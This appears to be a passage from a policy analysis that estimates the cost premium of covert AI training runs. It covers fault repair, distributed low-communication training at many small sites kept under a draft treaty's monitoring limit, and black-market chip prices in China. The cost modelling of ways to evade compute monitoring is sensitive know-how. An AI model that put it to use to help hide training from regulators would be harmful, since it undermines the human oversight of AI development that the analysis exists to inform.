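| 16 H100-equivalents | $0.125 million | 800% |

The last row shows the largest group of chips that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Nobody would pay a permanent crew for so little equipment, so an owner with hundreds of such groups would have to leave them unattended and send technicians when something broke. Each additional employee is also a potential informant, and that risk raises the chance of being caught but not the cost of the project.

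### Faults, spare parts and lost hours

Slow repairs raise the cost of a run by lowering utilization. If they cut the chips' running time from 90 to 70 percent of the year, a utilization of 40 percent falls to 31 percent. Each useful hour then costs 29 percent more (90 / 70 = 1.29).

Large declared runs lose little time to faults. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, kept a run on 9,600 chips working for 97 percent of a three-month period, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training because software handled almost every interruption automatically and staff had to step in significantly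 only three times.

Newer figures from Meta include one rate below that of 2024 and one above it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that is about 40 percent fewer per chip than in 2024. It also reports a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips, well above the 2024 rate per chip.

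At the 2024 rate, a fleet of 10,000 H100s would have nearly four hardware interruptions a day, or about 1,100 in the roughly ten months it would need to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This is an upper estimate of repair visits, since a restart clears some faults and one bad machine can cause many interruptions. For example, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 cases of corrupted calculations to seven servers. Even if every interruption required a visit, at an assumed $1,000 each, the visits would add less than 2 percent to the run's cost of roughly $60 million.

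Leaving chips idle until a technician arrives could cost more. Large sites avoid this by keeping spare servers ready. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week while training an openly documented model on 480 chips. The project kept four spare servers for the 60 in use, or about 7 percent extra. A group of 16 chips has only two servers, so a single spare would add 50 percent to the hardware and over a third to the total bill.

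For such a small group, waiting is cheaper. At the 2024 rate, the group would have a hardware fault about every 170 days. If each fault stopped the whole group for a week, it would lose 4 percent of its time, or 8 percent if each stop lasted two weeks. Running time would fall from 90 to 70 percent of hours only if repairs took about seven weeks on average. A loss that large is therefore more likely to come from a shortage of replacement parts than from the technicians' travel time.

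This calculation assumes that the other groups keep working while one is down. In conventional training they can't, because every chip has to finish its part of a step before any can start the next. Salpekar and colleagues show that a run on 100,000 chips, with a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart, spends only 44 percent of its time training. Their solution divides the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that when a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut each stoppage to three minutes, which would raise the share of time spent training to 80 percent. A covert run at hundreds of sites would need software that can do the same, since several sites would be down on any given day.

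### Linking a few large sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the most detailed public estimate of what it costs to connect distant data centers. Epoch AI wanted to know whether American developers could train a very large model without finding 10 GW of power in one place, and did not consider secrecy. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with at least 300 MW to spare, and planned a data center next to each one. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the data centers.

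Each site in this design holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of text. It then calculates how the parameters should change, exchanges these corrections with the other sites, and updates its copy with the combined result. The example run trains a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days, which leaves about five seconds to process each batch. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that it would lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring, and sending the corrections takes about 190 milliseconds if each link can carry 6 million billion bits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

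The network connecting the sites adds less than 0.2 percent to the capital cost. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the computing equipment another $150 billion. The delay from exchanging data between sites matters more, because a run that takes 5 percent longer needs all the chips, buildings and staff for 5 percent longer. Epoch AI considers the 5 percent figure pessimistic, since the sites can exchange some of the data while the chips are still calculating.

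*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions a much higher premium, 30 percent for a run split between 20 data centers, but only as a hypothetical example of an extra cost that a state could easily afford.

Large developers have begun to train openly across several sites. Google split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI. In November 2025 Microsoft connected a new data center in Atlanta to one about 700 miles away in Wisconsin, GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reported. Microsoft explains in *Infinite scale* (2025) that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at any single facility. Its private network includes 120,000 miles of fiber, some new and some bought years earlier, according to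 the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

Developers still seem to prefer a single site when they can get one. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for the power capacity of one AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Separate sites need more complicated software and separate permits, and each link between them adds a point of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to split their runs only when no single location can supply enough power. As more declared runs have to be split for that reason, splitting a covert run between a few large sites will add less to the extra cost of secrecy, because the declared run would bear the same cost.

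A covert owner gains little from this design, however, because a site that draws 300 MW is very hard to hide.

### Why hundreds of small sites cost more to link

After each batch, every site has to send a correction for every parameter in the model, no matter how few chips it has. Dividing a run among 600 sites instead of 23 greatly reduces the computation at each site but not the data each site has to send.

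Ordinary internet connections are much too slow for sites to exchange corrections after every batch. Epoch AI calculates that a business line of 10 billion bits a second could carry the corrections for a model of 560 million parameters in about a second. Llama 3.1-405B is over 700 times larger, so one exchange would take about 11 minutes. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s would need only about ten seconds to process one of the 16-million-token batches that Meta used for most of that model's training, so the chips would sit idle more than 98 percent of the time. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*. At that speed, each exchange would take 30 hours.

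Private fiber would be fast enough, but a small project can't spread its cost over enough chips. Epoch AI allows roughly $60,000 per kilometer, of which $53,000 is for laying the cable underground. That part costs the same whether the cable serves 300 MW or 16 chips. Laying the full 4,800 kilometers would cost about $250 million, or $33 million a year at the recovery factor of 0.13 that Epoch AI uses for buildings. A fleet of 10,000 H100s costs $78 million a year when declared openly, so laying the cable would by itself add over 40 percent.

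The owner could save most of that money by keeping the sites closer together. A 500-kilometer network would add about 4 percent a year if it stayed in use for decades. If the owner abandoned it after one run, the full $27 million would add more than 40 percent to that run's cost. Digging hundreds of kilometers of trenches also requires permits and attracts attention.

Epoch AI notes that a run at more than 1,000 sites would need entirely different methods, and that very small data centers have little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them". The main alternative to private fiber is low-communication training, which can use ordinary connections but improves the model less for the same amount of computation.

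## The computation lost when distant sites train one model

Low-communication training wastes almost no computation when it uses a few large sites. The waste grows with the number of sites, and by Rahman's figures it makes a very large run at thousands of small sites more than a hundred times as expensive as a declared run that produces an equally good model.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

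In ordinary training, all copies of the model exchange corrections after every batch of text. A large model doesn't fit into the memory of one chip, so developers split each copy among a group of chips, which exchange intermediate results many times per batch.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that developers keep the heaviest exchanges inside a server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, because links between servers carry only tens. A home connection is thousands of times slower than either.

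Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how fast the links between sites need to be to train a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B. If the sites exchange corrections after every step, keeping the chips busy half the time takes links of about 127 gigabits per second (Gbps), and keeping them busy 95 percent of the time takes 324 Gbps. If the sites exchange data only once every 300 steps, these requirements fall to 0.7 and 13 Gbps.

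### Local steps and occasional averaging

The leading family of low-communication methods is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023.

Every site starts with the same parameters, θ. Site number m trains its copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others, and ends up with slightly different parameters, θ_m. It then sends out the total change, Δ_m = θ − θ_m. The system averages the changes from all M sites:

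**Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M**

The simplest way to update the shared model is to subtract this average from θ. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so each update carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, which produces better models than plain averaging. All sites then copy the new parameters and begin the next round. With H = 30, they exchange data one-thirtieth as often as in ordinary training.

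Some newer versions save more by sending the model in pieces while the chips keep calculating, and others by compressing the changes. In the largest published run of this kind, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*, each site sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using two bits for each plus its position. This made the messages 146 times smaller. Each site carried over most of what it left out, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. Because the sites also exchanged changes only every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent everything after every step.

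### Where the computation is lost

Rahman's model expresses each kind of loss as a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

**useful computation = operations performed × η × χ**

**η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act**

The result is the computation that would produce an equally good model in one data center. The training efficiency factor η accounts for computation lost by training at separate sites, and χ (chi) for computation lost by training a model of the wrong size.

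The first factor, η_H, accounts for infrequent averaging. Between averages, each site's copy of the model trains without the other sites' updates, so the copies drift apart. Rahman uses the formula η_H = 1 − α log₁₀ H, where H is the number of steps between averages and α gets smaller as models get larger. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so averaging every 50 steps gives a factor of about 0.91. In the runs Rahman models, the loss from infrequent averaging is between 2 and 10 percent of the computation.

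In the model, compressing the exchanges 150-fold loses only 1 percent of the computation (η_comp). The evidence for such a small loss is thin. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated compressed exchanges between four sites. In a tiny network trained until it stopped improving, sending five bits per value raised the final error by 0.4 percent, four bits by 1.8 percent and three bits by 5.2 percent. A small language model at the start of its training tolerated a single bit per value. Reddy notes that nobody has measured how much precision a language model needs late in training.

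Disagreement between the copies causes the largest loss in most of Rahman's runs. Its factor, η_rep, ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. If two copies walk down into parallel valleys, the average of their positions may be on the hill between them.

Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) explain this more exactly in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*. When more copies share a fixed amount of data, each copy gets smaller batches, so its corrections are noisier. The optimizer, the part of the software that turns corrections into changes to the parameters, also rescales the corrections nonlinearly. The average of the separately rescaled changes therefore differs from the change that the averaged correction would have produced. This difference appears at the first step, even if all the copies start identical and train on the same kind of data.

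The last part of η, η_act, applies only when a model is too large for one site. Several sites then each hold part of the model and send one another intermediate results over the internet. They have to compress these results, which introduces errors, and η_act accounts for the damage those errors cause. If every site holds the whole model, η_act is 1.

Limited memory also explains χ. Any amount of computation has a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. Charles and colleagues use a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With C = 6ND, this gives C = 120N², so the best use of 10^26 FLOP is a model with about 900 billion parameters. A small site doesn't have enough memory for such a model, so its owner has to train a smaller one on much more text, and the extra text improves it less and less. The model in Rahman's 10^26 run has 180 billion parameters and processes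 51 times as much text as is efficient for its size. Its χ is 0.21, which means that almost four-fifths of the computation left after the other losses adds nothing to the quality of the model.

### What the hardware costs

Rahman's simulator searches for the cheapest hardware that can perform a given amount of computation within 740 days. The computation figure accounts for the losses in η but not those in χ. Every site must stay below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and use a home-grade connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbps). Costs cover the purchase of chips, servers and networking, but not electricity, buildings or staff.

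The table shows the results for the draft treaty's limit (10^24 FLOP), the European threshold (10^25), the Californian threshold (10^26), and four well-known models. The sizes of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are third-party estimates.

| Target in FLOP | η | χ | Equally good declared run | Hardware cost | Multiple of declared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 |
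| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.60 | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million | 1.9 |
| 10^25 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $30.7 million | 4.8 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million | 12 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million | 37 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion | 120 |
| 10^26 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion | 180 |

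The last column is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in Rahman. According to Rahman, 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much at scattered sites as in one place, so the hardware for a declared run of that size would cost about $10 million, or $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP. The multiple is each covert cost divided by the declared cost of an equally good model. At 10^25 FLOP it is 4.8 instead of 3 because the threefold figure is for equal amounts of computation and does not include χ.

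Increasing a secret training run from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP raises the hardware cost about 2,400 times. The computation increases only about 80 times, rather than 100, because the smallest run overshoots its target by 30 percent. The model from the larger run is also only as good as one from a declared run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the owner gets about 16 times as much useful computation for 2,400 times the money.

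The efficiency factors explain only part of the difference between the smallest and largest runs. About 78 percent of operations contribute to the model's quality in the smallest run and 8 percent in the largest, a ninefold difference. The rest comes from idle chips, since the smallest run performs about 10^18 operations per dollar of hardware and the largest performs a fifteenth as many with the same type of chip. The chips in the largest run must therefore be idle more than 90 percent of the time, presumably because the model is split between sites that pass intermediate results over home internet connections.

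The multiples in the upper half of the range may be too high. Rahman's simulator minimizes the cost of a given amount of computation, so an owner who cared only about quality could probably find a cheaper way to get it. Developers also often train a smaller model on extra text because smaller models are cheaper to use afterward. Rahman considers the quality adjustment (χ) too harsh for moderate cases of this, although 51 times the efficient amount of text is well beyond moderate. Without χ, the multiple at 10^26 would be 38 instead of 180.

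The restriction to tiny sites matters even more. Rahman concludes that an owner could evade the EU's AI Act with $31 million of hardware and California's SB 53 with $3.8 billion. But neither law limits how much hardware an owner can run at one site without registering it. An owner who only has to hide from those laws could use larger sites, and Rahman notes that the cost then rises much more slowly. The two totals are the cost of passing the European and Californian thresholds while also staying within a hardware limit that so far exists only in a draft treaty. (Rahman also proposes adding a limit on memory to the treaty, which would raise the cost further.)

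### How the cost changes with bandwidth

Rahman repeated the calculation for 10^25 FLOP with different connections. The last two columns are again based on the assumption that a declared run needs $1 million of hardware per 10^24 FLOP.

| Connection at each site | Hardware cost | Multiple for equal computation | Multiple for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | $2.8 billion | 280 | 290 |
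| 30 Mbps | $119 million | 12 | 19 |
| China's average | $34 million | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 100 Mbps | $31 million | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 300 Mbps | $19 million | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 Mbps | $13 million | 1.2 | 2.3 |

With a slower connection, the sites have to train longer before averaging their copies of the model, so the copies drift further apart and the owner needs more sites to compensate. The factor η falls from 0.82 at 1,000 Mbps to 0.37 at 100 Mbps and 0.15 at 30 Mbps. At 10 Mbps, splitting the model between sites is cheapest, and the chips again spend most of their time waiting.

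The slowest connections in the table are unlikely to matter in practice. Rahman points out that each site would hold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware, so a faster connection would add almost nothing to the cost. The average American connection already gives the same result as 100 Mbps. The distance between sites makes little difference, because sending the data takes far longer than the signal's round trip.

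More bandwidth alone can't remove the premium. At 1,000 Mbps the sites waste little computation through disagreement, but an equally good model still costs more than twice as much as in a declared run. Most of the remaining premium comes from χ, because a faster connection doesn't give a small site more memory.

### How the model compares with experiments on copies

Charles and colleagues provide the best data for checking how much disagreement between copies harms training. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one to eight copies, and compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for the largest of these. They then tested two bigger models, including one with 10 billion parameters, for which four copies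 raised the loss by 0.29 percent and two copies lowered it by 0.19 percent.

In the ordinary training runs, loss was roughly proportional to N^−0.095, where N is the number of parameters. Computation grew as N² because the amount of text increased along with N. Making up for a 1 percent higher loss therefore takes about 23 percent more computation. By this measure, training with eight copies took about 25 percent more computation at 2.4 billion parameters, and training with four took about 6 percent more at 10 billion.

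To predict larger runs, Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to all their DiLoCo results:

**loss = 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116**

Converted in the same way, this means M copies need about M^0.24 times as much computation as one. Thirty copies need 2.2 times as much, which is an efficiency factor of 0.45. Rahman's η for the 10^25 run, which uses a similar number of copies and includes the other losses, is 0.37, so Rahman's most important factor agrees reasonably well with the published formula.

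The formula probably overestimates the penalty for large models, because it assumes the same penalty at every model size. It predicts that training with four copies takes 39 percent more computation than training with one, but in the test at 10 billion parameters the difference was about 10 percent.

A second set of formulas underestimates the penalty. Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of copies, and these curves imply that the penalty disappears above about 4 billion parameters with four copies and about 10 billion with eight. But in tests at 4 and 10 billion parameters, training with four copies was still slightly worse than ordinary training. The real penalty for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters probably lies between the predictions of the two sets of formulas. If so, Rahman's estimate for a 10^25 run is somewhat too high, but no one has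 published a test with dozens of copies at that size.

### Decoupled DiLoCo and Covenant-72B

With Decoupled DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's newest version of the method, the loss can be small at a few well-connected sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained using eight copies, matched conventionally trained ones. After a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for its conventional counterpart. Such averages vary by a few tenths of a point from run to run, so a loss of 10 or 20 percent of the computation could go undetected.

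In this version, a site that breaks down or falls behind doesn't delay the others. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, the eight copies did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training. A developer training openly might therefore choose the method for its reliability, which would reduce the part of the premium due to secrecy.

The company has also used the method over real distances. Its announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of 2 to 5 Gbps, over 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. The data centers had far better connections than homes do, so the result supports a premium near zero for a few large sites but is weak evidence about thousands of small ones.

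Covenant-72B is closer to the covert case because it used ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants at a time, and 17 on average, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. In a typical round, they computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a 10-billion-parameter model, the chips were busy 82 percent of the time.

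Covenant-72B's quality is harder to interpret. Lidin and colleagues compared it with LLM360's K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in one place on 1.4 trillion tokens, and with Meta's Llama 2-70B, trained on 2 trillion. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, slightly ahead of K2 (65.5) and Llama 2 (65.6). On HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, it scored 80.6 percent, behind both (82.9 and 84.3).

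Rahman takes these results as support for the simulator, which now uses Covenant's compression by default. They show that the method works with a model of this size, but we can't infer η from them. The formula from Charles and colleagues gives a factor of about one half for 17 copies, so Covenant's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP would be equivalent to about 2.5 × 10^23 in one data center, less than half of what K2 used. Covenant still roughly matched K2, which could mean that the true loss was smaller or that Covenant had better training data. Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled, and they attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes.

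### Results since Rahman's model

Several groups have published new results since Rahman's paper came out in May 2026, and most of them point to lower costs.

The most relevant system is Agora, which splits a model between participants who each hold only one part. In Rahman's largest runs, this kind of splitting leaves the chips idle almost all the time. With Agora, Avraham and colleagues compressed the data passing between the parts about a hundredfold and trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The run lasted 40 days and had 330 contributors, many of whom came and went, and most used consumer hardware on home connections. The final model was nearly as good as one trained in a single place. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63 percent as much text as a conventional data center would have, so it needed about 60 percent more computing power for the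 same amount of text.

If that efficiency held at a larger scale, it would greatly cut the cost of Rahman's 10^26 run. But the experiment used only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times less. Its participants were also volunteers, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes such community efforts from training across several clusters. A covert run would more likely have a single owner, who could choose reliable hardware and wouldn't have to guard against strangers sending bad data.

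Better optimizers could reduce the disagreement between copies. Belilovsky and colleagues tested 8 to 96 copies and confirmed that quality falls steadily as copies are added while the amount of training stays fixed. But their best optimizers reduced the degradation by up to 6 percent at 96 copies, relative to existing methods. For comparison, under the formula from Charles and colleagues, using 96 copies raises loss by a little over 5 percent in total. The new optimizers also improved relative to ordinary training as the models grew.

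*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that the sites don't have to agree on exactly the same average. Approximate averaging kept the chips much busier, and the resulting models were comparable or almost identical in quality to DiLoCo's.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The larger scenarios extrapolate these factors to models at least ten times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. The estimate for 10^24 FLOP needs little extrapolation and is probably about right. The 10^26 estimate is much less certain, especially because it relies on splitting the model between sites. Under pessimistic assumptions about compression, splitting a model into eight parts reduces η_act to 0.56, and useful computation at about 2,000 sites falls by almost half. The conversion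 from loss to computation is also uncertain, because the research behind it stopped at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the error could go in either direction.

Some of Rahman's assumptions may overstate the computation lost by hiding training. Rahman mostly assumes that performance gets worse beyond the scale of existing experiments, and counts only techniques that researchers have already demonstrated. The results from Agora and from Belilovsky and colleagues suggest that these assumptions are too cautious.

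Other assumptions favor the owner. The simulator has all sites finish their work at the same moment, although methods like Decoupled DiLoCo reduce the effect of delays. The simulator also lets the owner train for two years, despite the growing risk of discovery.

The most generous assumption is that the owner never runs out of fresh text. Rahman acknowledges that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has assembled from the open web. The formula C = 6ND gives an even higher number. The 10^26 run performs about 2.5 × 10^26 operations on a model with 180 billion parameters, which implies 235 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. The owner would have to repeat much of the text many times, and each repetition improves the model less.

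## The price of chips bought outside legal channels

Computing equipment makes up about 73 percent of the cost of declared training, so a markup on chips can raise the total far more than expensive power or buildings can. The chip markup is also the only part of the cost premium that people have observed in a real market. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and traders have smuggled them in and sold them at a markup. In mid-2025 the chips sold for about 50 percent more than the American price, and by December 2026 sellers were asking more than five times that price.

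### Prices from 2025 to December 2026

Most of the recent reports concern a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which went on sale in September 2025. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters on April 30, in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, that the server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China, up from about 4 million in late 2025. Two of their sources put the American price at about $550,000, up from about $500,000. The markup therefore rose from roughly 14 percent to 82 percent in a few months.

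In June the Financial Times found prices above 8 million yuan, according to James (2026) in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Servers with A100 chips, a five-year-old model, had tripled in price to as much as 600,000 yuan. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* adds that the price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, had risen from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000.

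Prices then rose faster. On August 3, the Chinese technology site Leiphone reported a price of more than 12 million yuan for a B300 server, with sellers changing their quotes daily instead of weekly (雷峰网, *B300半年涨三倍*). The business magazine Caijing put the price at over 15 million yuan in September and over 17 million on October 10 (财经杂志, *倒卖B300*, 2026). In November, Downing reported $2.8 million (*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026), and Ferreira reported up to $3.4 million (*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, 2026). The latest figure is $3 million, from the South China Morning Post as cited by 方 (*美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, 2026).

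The table compares these prices with the American price, which is taken as $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 throughout 2026. The first row is for an older server with eight B200 chips, for which DIGITIMES reported both the price and the markup. Where a source gives only yuan, the conversion uses 7 yuan to the dollar for 2025 and 6.7 from August 2026, the rate that Caijing's figures imply.

| Date | Price in China | Markup over US price | Increase in total bill | Source |
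|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (B200) | $420,000–490,000 | 50% | 37% | DIGITIMES |
| Late 2025 | $570,000 | 14% | 10% | Reuters |
| April 2026 | $1.0 million | 82% | 60% | Reuters |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | 100% | 73% | TechSpot |
| August 2026 | over $1.8 million | 226% | 165% | 雷峰网 |
| September 2026 | over $2.2 million | 307% | 224% | 财经杂志 |
| October 10, 2026 | over $2.5 million | 361% | 264% | 财经杂志 |
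| November 9, 2026 | $2.8 million | 409% | 299% | Downing |
| November 26, 2026 | up to $3.4 million | 518% | 378% | Ferreira |
| December 3, 2026 | $3.0 million | 445% | 325% | 方 |

A run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $60 million when openly declared would cost about $96 million at April's price and $255 million at December's. Both figures are slightly too high because they apply the markup to all computing equipment, including network parts that may be available at normal prices.

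The later rows are also less reliable than the earlier ones because they are asking prices, and few servers may sell at those prices. One broker whom Caijing followed spent two months looking for B300 servers in Shenzhen without closing a deal. Caijing gave a range of 5.5 to 7 million yuan for April, which suggests that Reuters reported the top of the market that month. At 5.5 million yuan, the markup would have been closer to 45 percent.

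### Why reports of the American price differ

The markup depends just as much on the American price, and reports of that price differ. 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026) puts it at about $400,000, which makes the June markup 175 percent instead of 100 percent.

Timing may explain part of the gap, since Reuters' sources saw the American price rise by 10 percent in a few months. Nvidia sells B300 servers under its own DGX name and partners such as Supermicro build others, and the price also varies with memory, storage and network cards. The $400,000 figure could be an older price or one for a more basic machine. The higher figure looks like the better guide for late 2026, because Ferreira puts Chinese prices at five to six times American ones, and a sixth of $3.4 million is about $570,000.

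### Rents have risen much less than purchase prices

A company that needs a server for one run can rent it. Reuters reported that renting one in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month in April, on a one-year contract. By mid-November the rent had reached 400,000 yuan, according to an investment blogger, 美股投资客 (2026), in *东南亚断货，国内英伟达B300现货价格暴涨三倍*. The blogger is a weak source, and gives a purchase price of 7 million yuan for the start of the year, while Reuters and Leiphone both put it near 4 million.

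If the Chinese rent is right, though, the markup was much smaller for renting than for buying. 方 gives the American rent for a B300 chip in late November as $7.19 an hour, or about $42,000 a month for a server of eight. The Chinese rent of 400,000 yuan a month is about $60,000, or 42 percent more. The Chinese purchase price at the time was around six times the American one.

The two markups can differ so much because most of the servers for rent entered China when they were cheaper. An owner who paid 4 million yuan in 2025 earns that back in ten months at the current rent, while a buyer who paid 23 million, the blogger's latest price, would need almost five years. Few buyers would accept such a slow return, which is another reason to suspect that not many servers sell at the highest prices. For a covert run, the rent is the better measure of what computing power costs in China, and it already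 includes the site and usually the electricity. But the landlord knows who the customer is and roughly how much computing they use.

### What moved the price

The rise began after US authorities charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, in March 2026 in a case about servers diverted to China. Reuters' sources named the case as the cause of the shortage. The Next Web (2026) says it apparently affected supply immediately, because other brokers and shippers realized they were taking a larger risk than they had thought. The timing of the rise fits this explanation, since Leiphone reports that the price was still just above 4 million yuan after the Spring Festival in February, and it had reached 7 million by the end of April.

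The size of the alleged Supermicro scheme helps explain why one case had such a large effect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists the publicly alleged cases of 2024 and 2025, which total 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 of them. The prosecution closed what may have been the largest single channel and frightened the people who ran the others.

China's customs service then froze shipments, according to the Financial Times report that James describes. Before the freeze, smugglers had mostly needed to get past only American controls, because Chinese rules allow imports of these chips if the importer clears customs and pays tax.

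Demand grew at the same time. Reuters cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's token usage rose from 5 percent to 32 percent in the year to March 2026. Leiphone reports that one large company in eastern China was trying to buy perhaps more than 10,000 B300 servers and pressed suppliers to limit sales to a rival. Legal supply did little to meet this demand. The US and Chinese governments had both approved exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but none had shipped by late April because the two governments disagreed over the conditions. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that small shipments of Nvidia chips began around September under tight controls.

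Until November, Chinese companies could also lawfully rent restricted chips in data centers abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). Nvidia had already begun requiring its cloud partners to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese business, according to Downing. A US rule that took effect on November 19 closed off remote access. Sellers outside China have since offered thousands of B300 chips meant for Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*), and Asian data centers have looked for American tenants instead (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*).

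The American rent for B300 chips fell about 7 percent from its October level, while 方 reports that the Chinese rent rose nearly 10 percent from mid-November. The chips became harder to use from China that month, but there was no worldwide shortage.

### How much of the markup is the cost of evasion

The price of a server in China includes the American price, the cost of getting it past the controls, and whatever extra buyers will pay because servers are scarce. Of the two additions, only the cost of getting past the controls would apply to every covert buyer, wherever they are. The extra for scarcity depends on how many others want the same chips.

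Prices from 2025 best show the cost of evasion itself, because chips were not very scarce that year. In July, when the markup was 50 percent, a distributor told the Financial Times, "There's no shortage" (Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). In late 2025 the markup was 14 percent, barely above China's 13 percent value-added tax on imports. Individual deals varied more widely. In two cases for which Epoch AI lists both prices, buyers paid 28 and 106 percent more than the maker's price.

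If evasion alone adds 14 to 50 percent to the price, it explains $77,000 to $275,000 of the $450,000 gap in April 2026, but at most a ninth of the gap in December. Scarcity explains only part of the rest, because the prosecutions also made smuggling riskier and smugglers want to be paid for that risk. Nobody has measured that effect separately.

Prices for future delivery set a rough upper limit on the cost of evasion. In early August, a supplier offered B300 servers in Shenzhen for $1.35 million each, with delivery in 8 to 12 weeks, according to Caijing, when servers already in the country cost over $1.8 million. The supplier still had to bring them in, so the price presumably covered the full cost of doing so, the risk and a profit. Subtracting the American price leaves at most about $800,000 per server for evasion that month, or 145 percent of the American price, and the actual cost was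 probably much lower.

If prices rose further, buyers would eventually go elsewhere. 方 reports that B300 servers are out of stock in Shenzhen, so buyers who want immediate delivery have to take H200, H100 or even A100 chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips.

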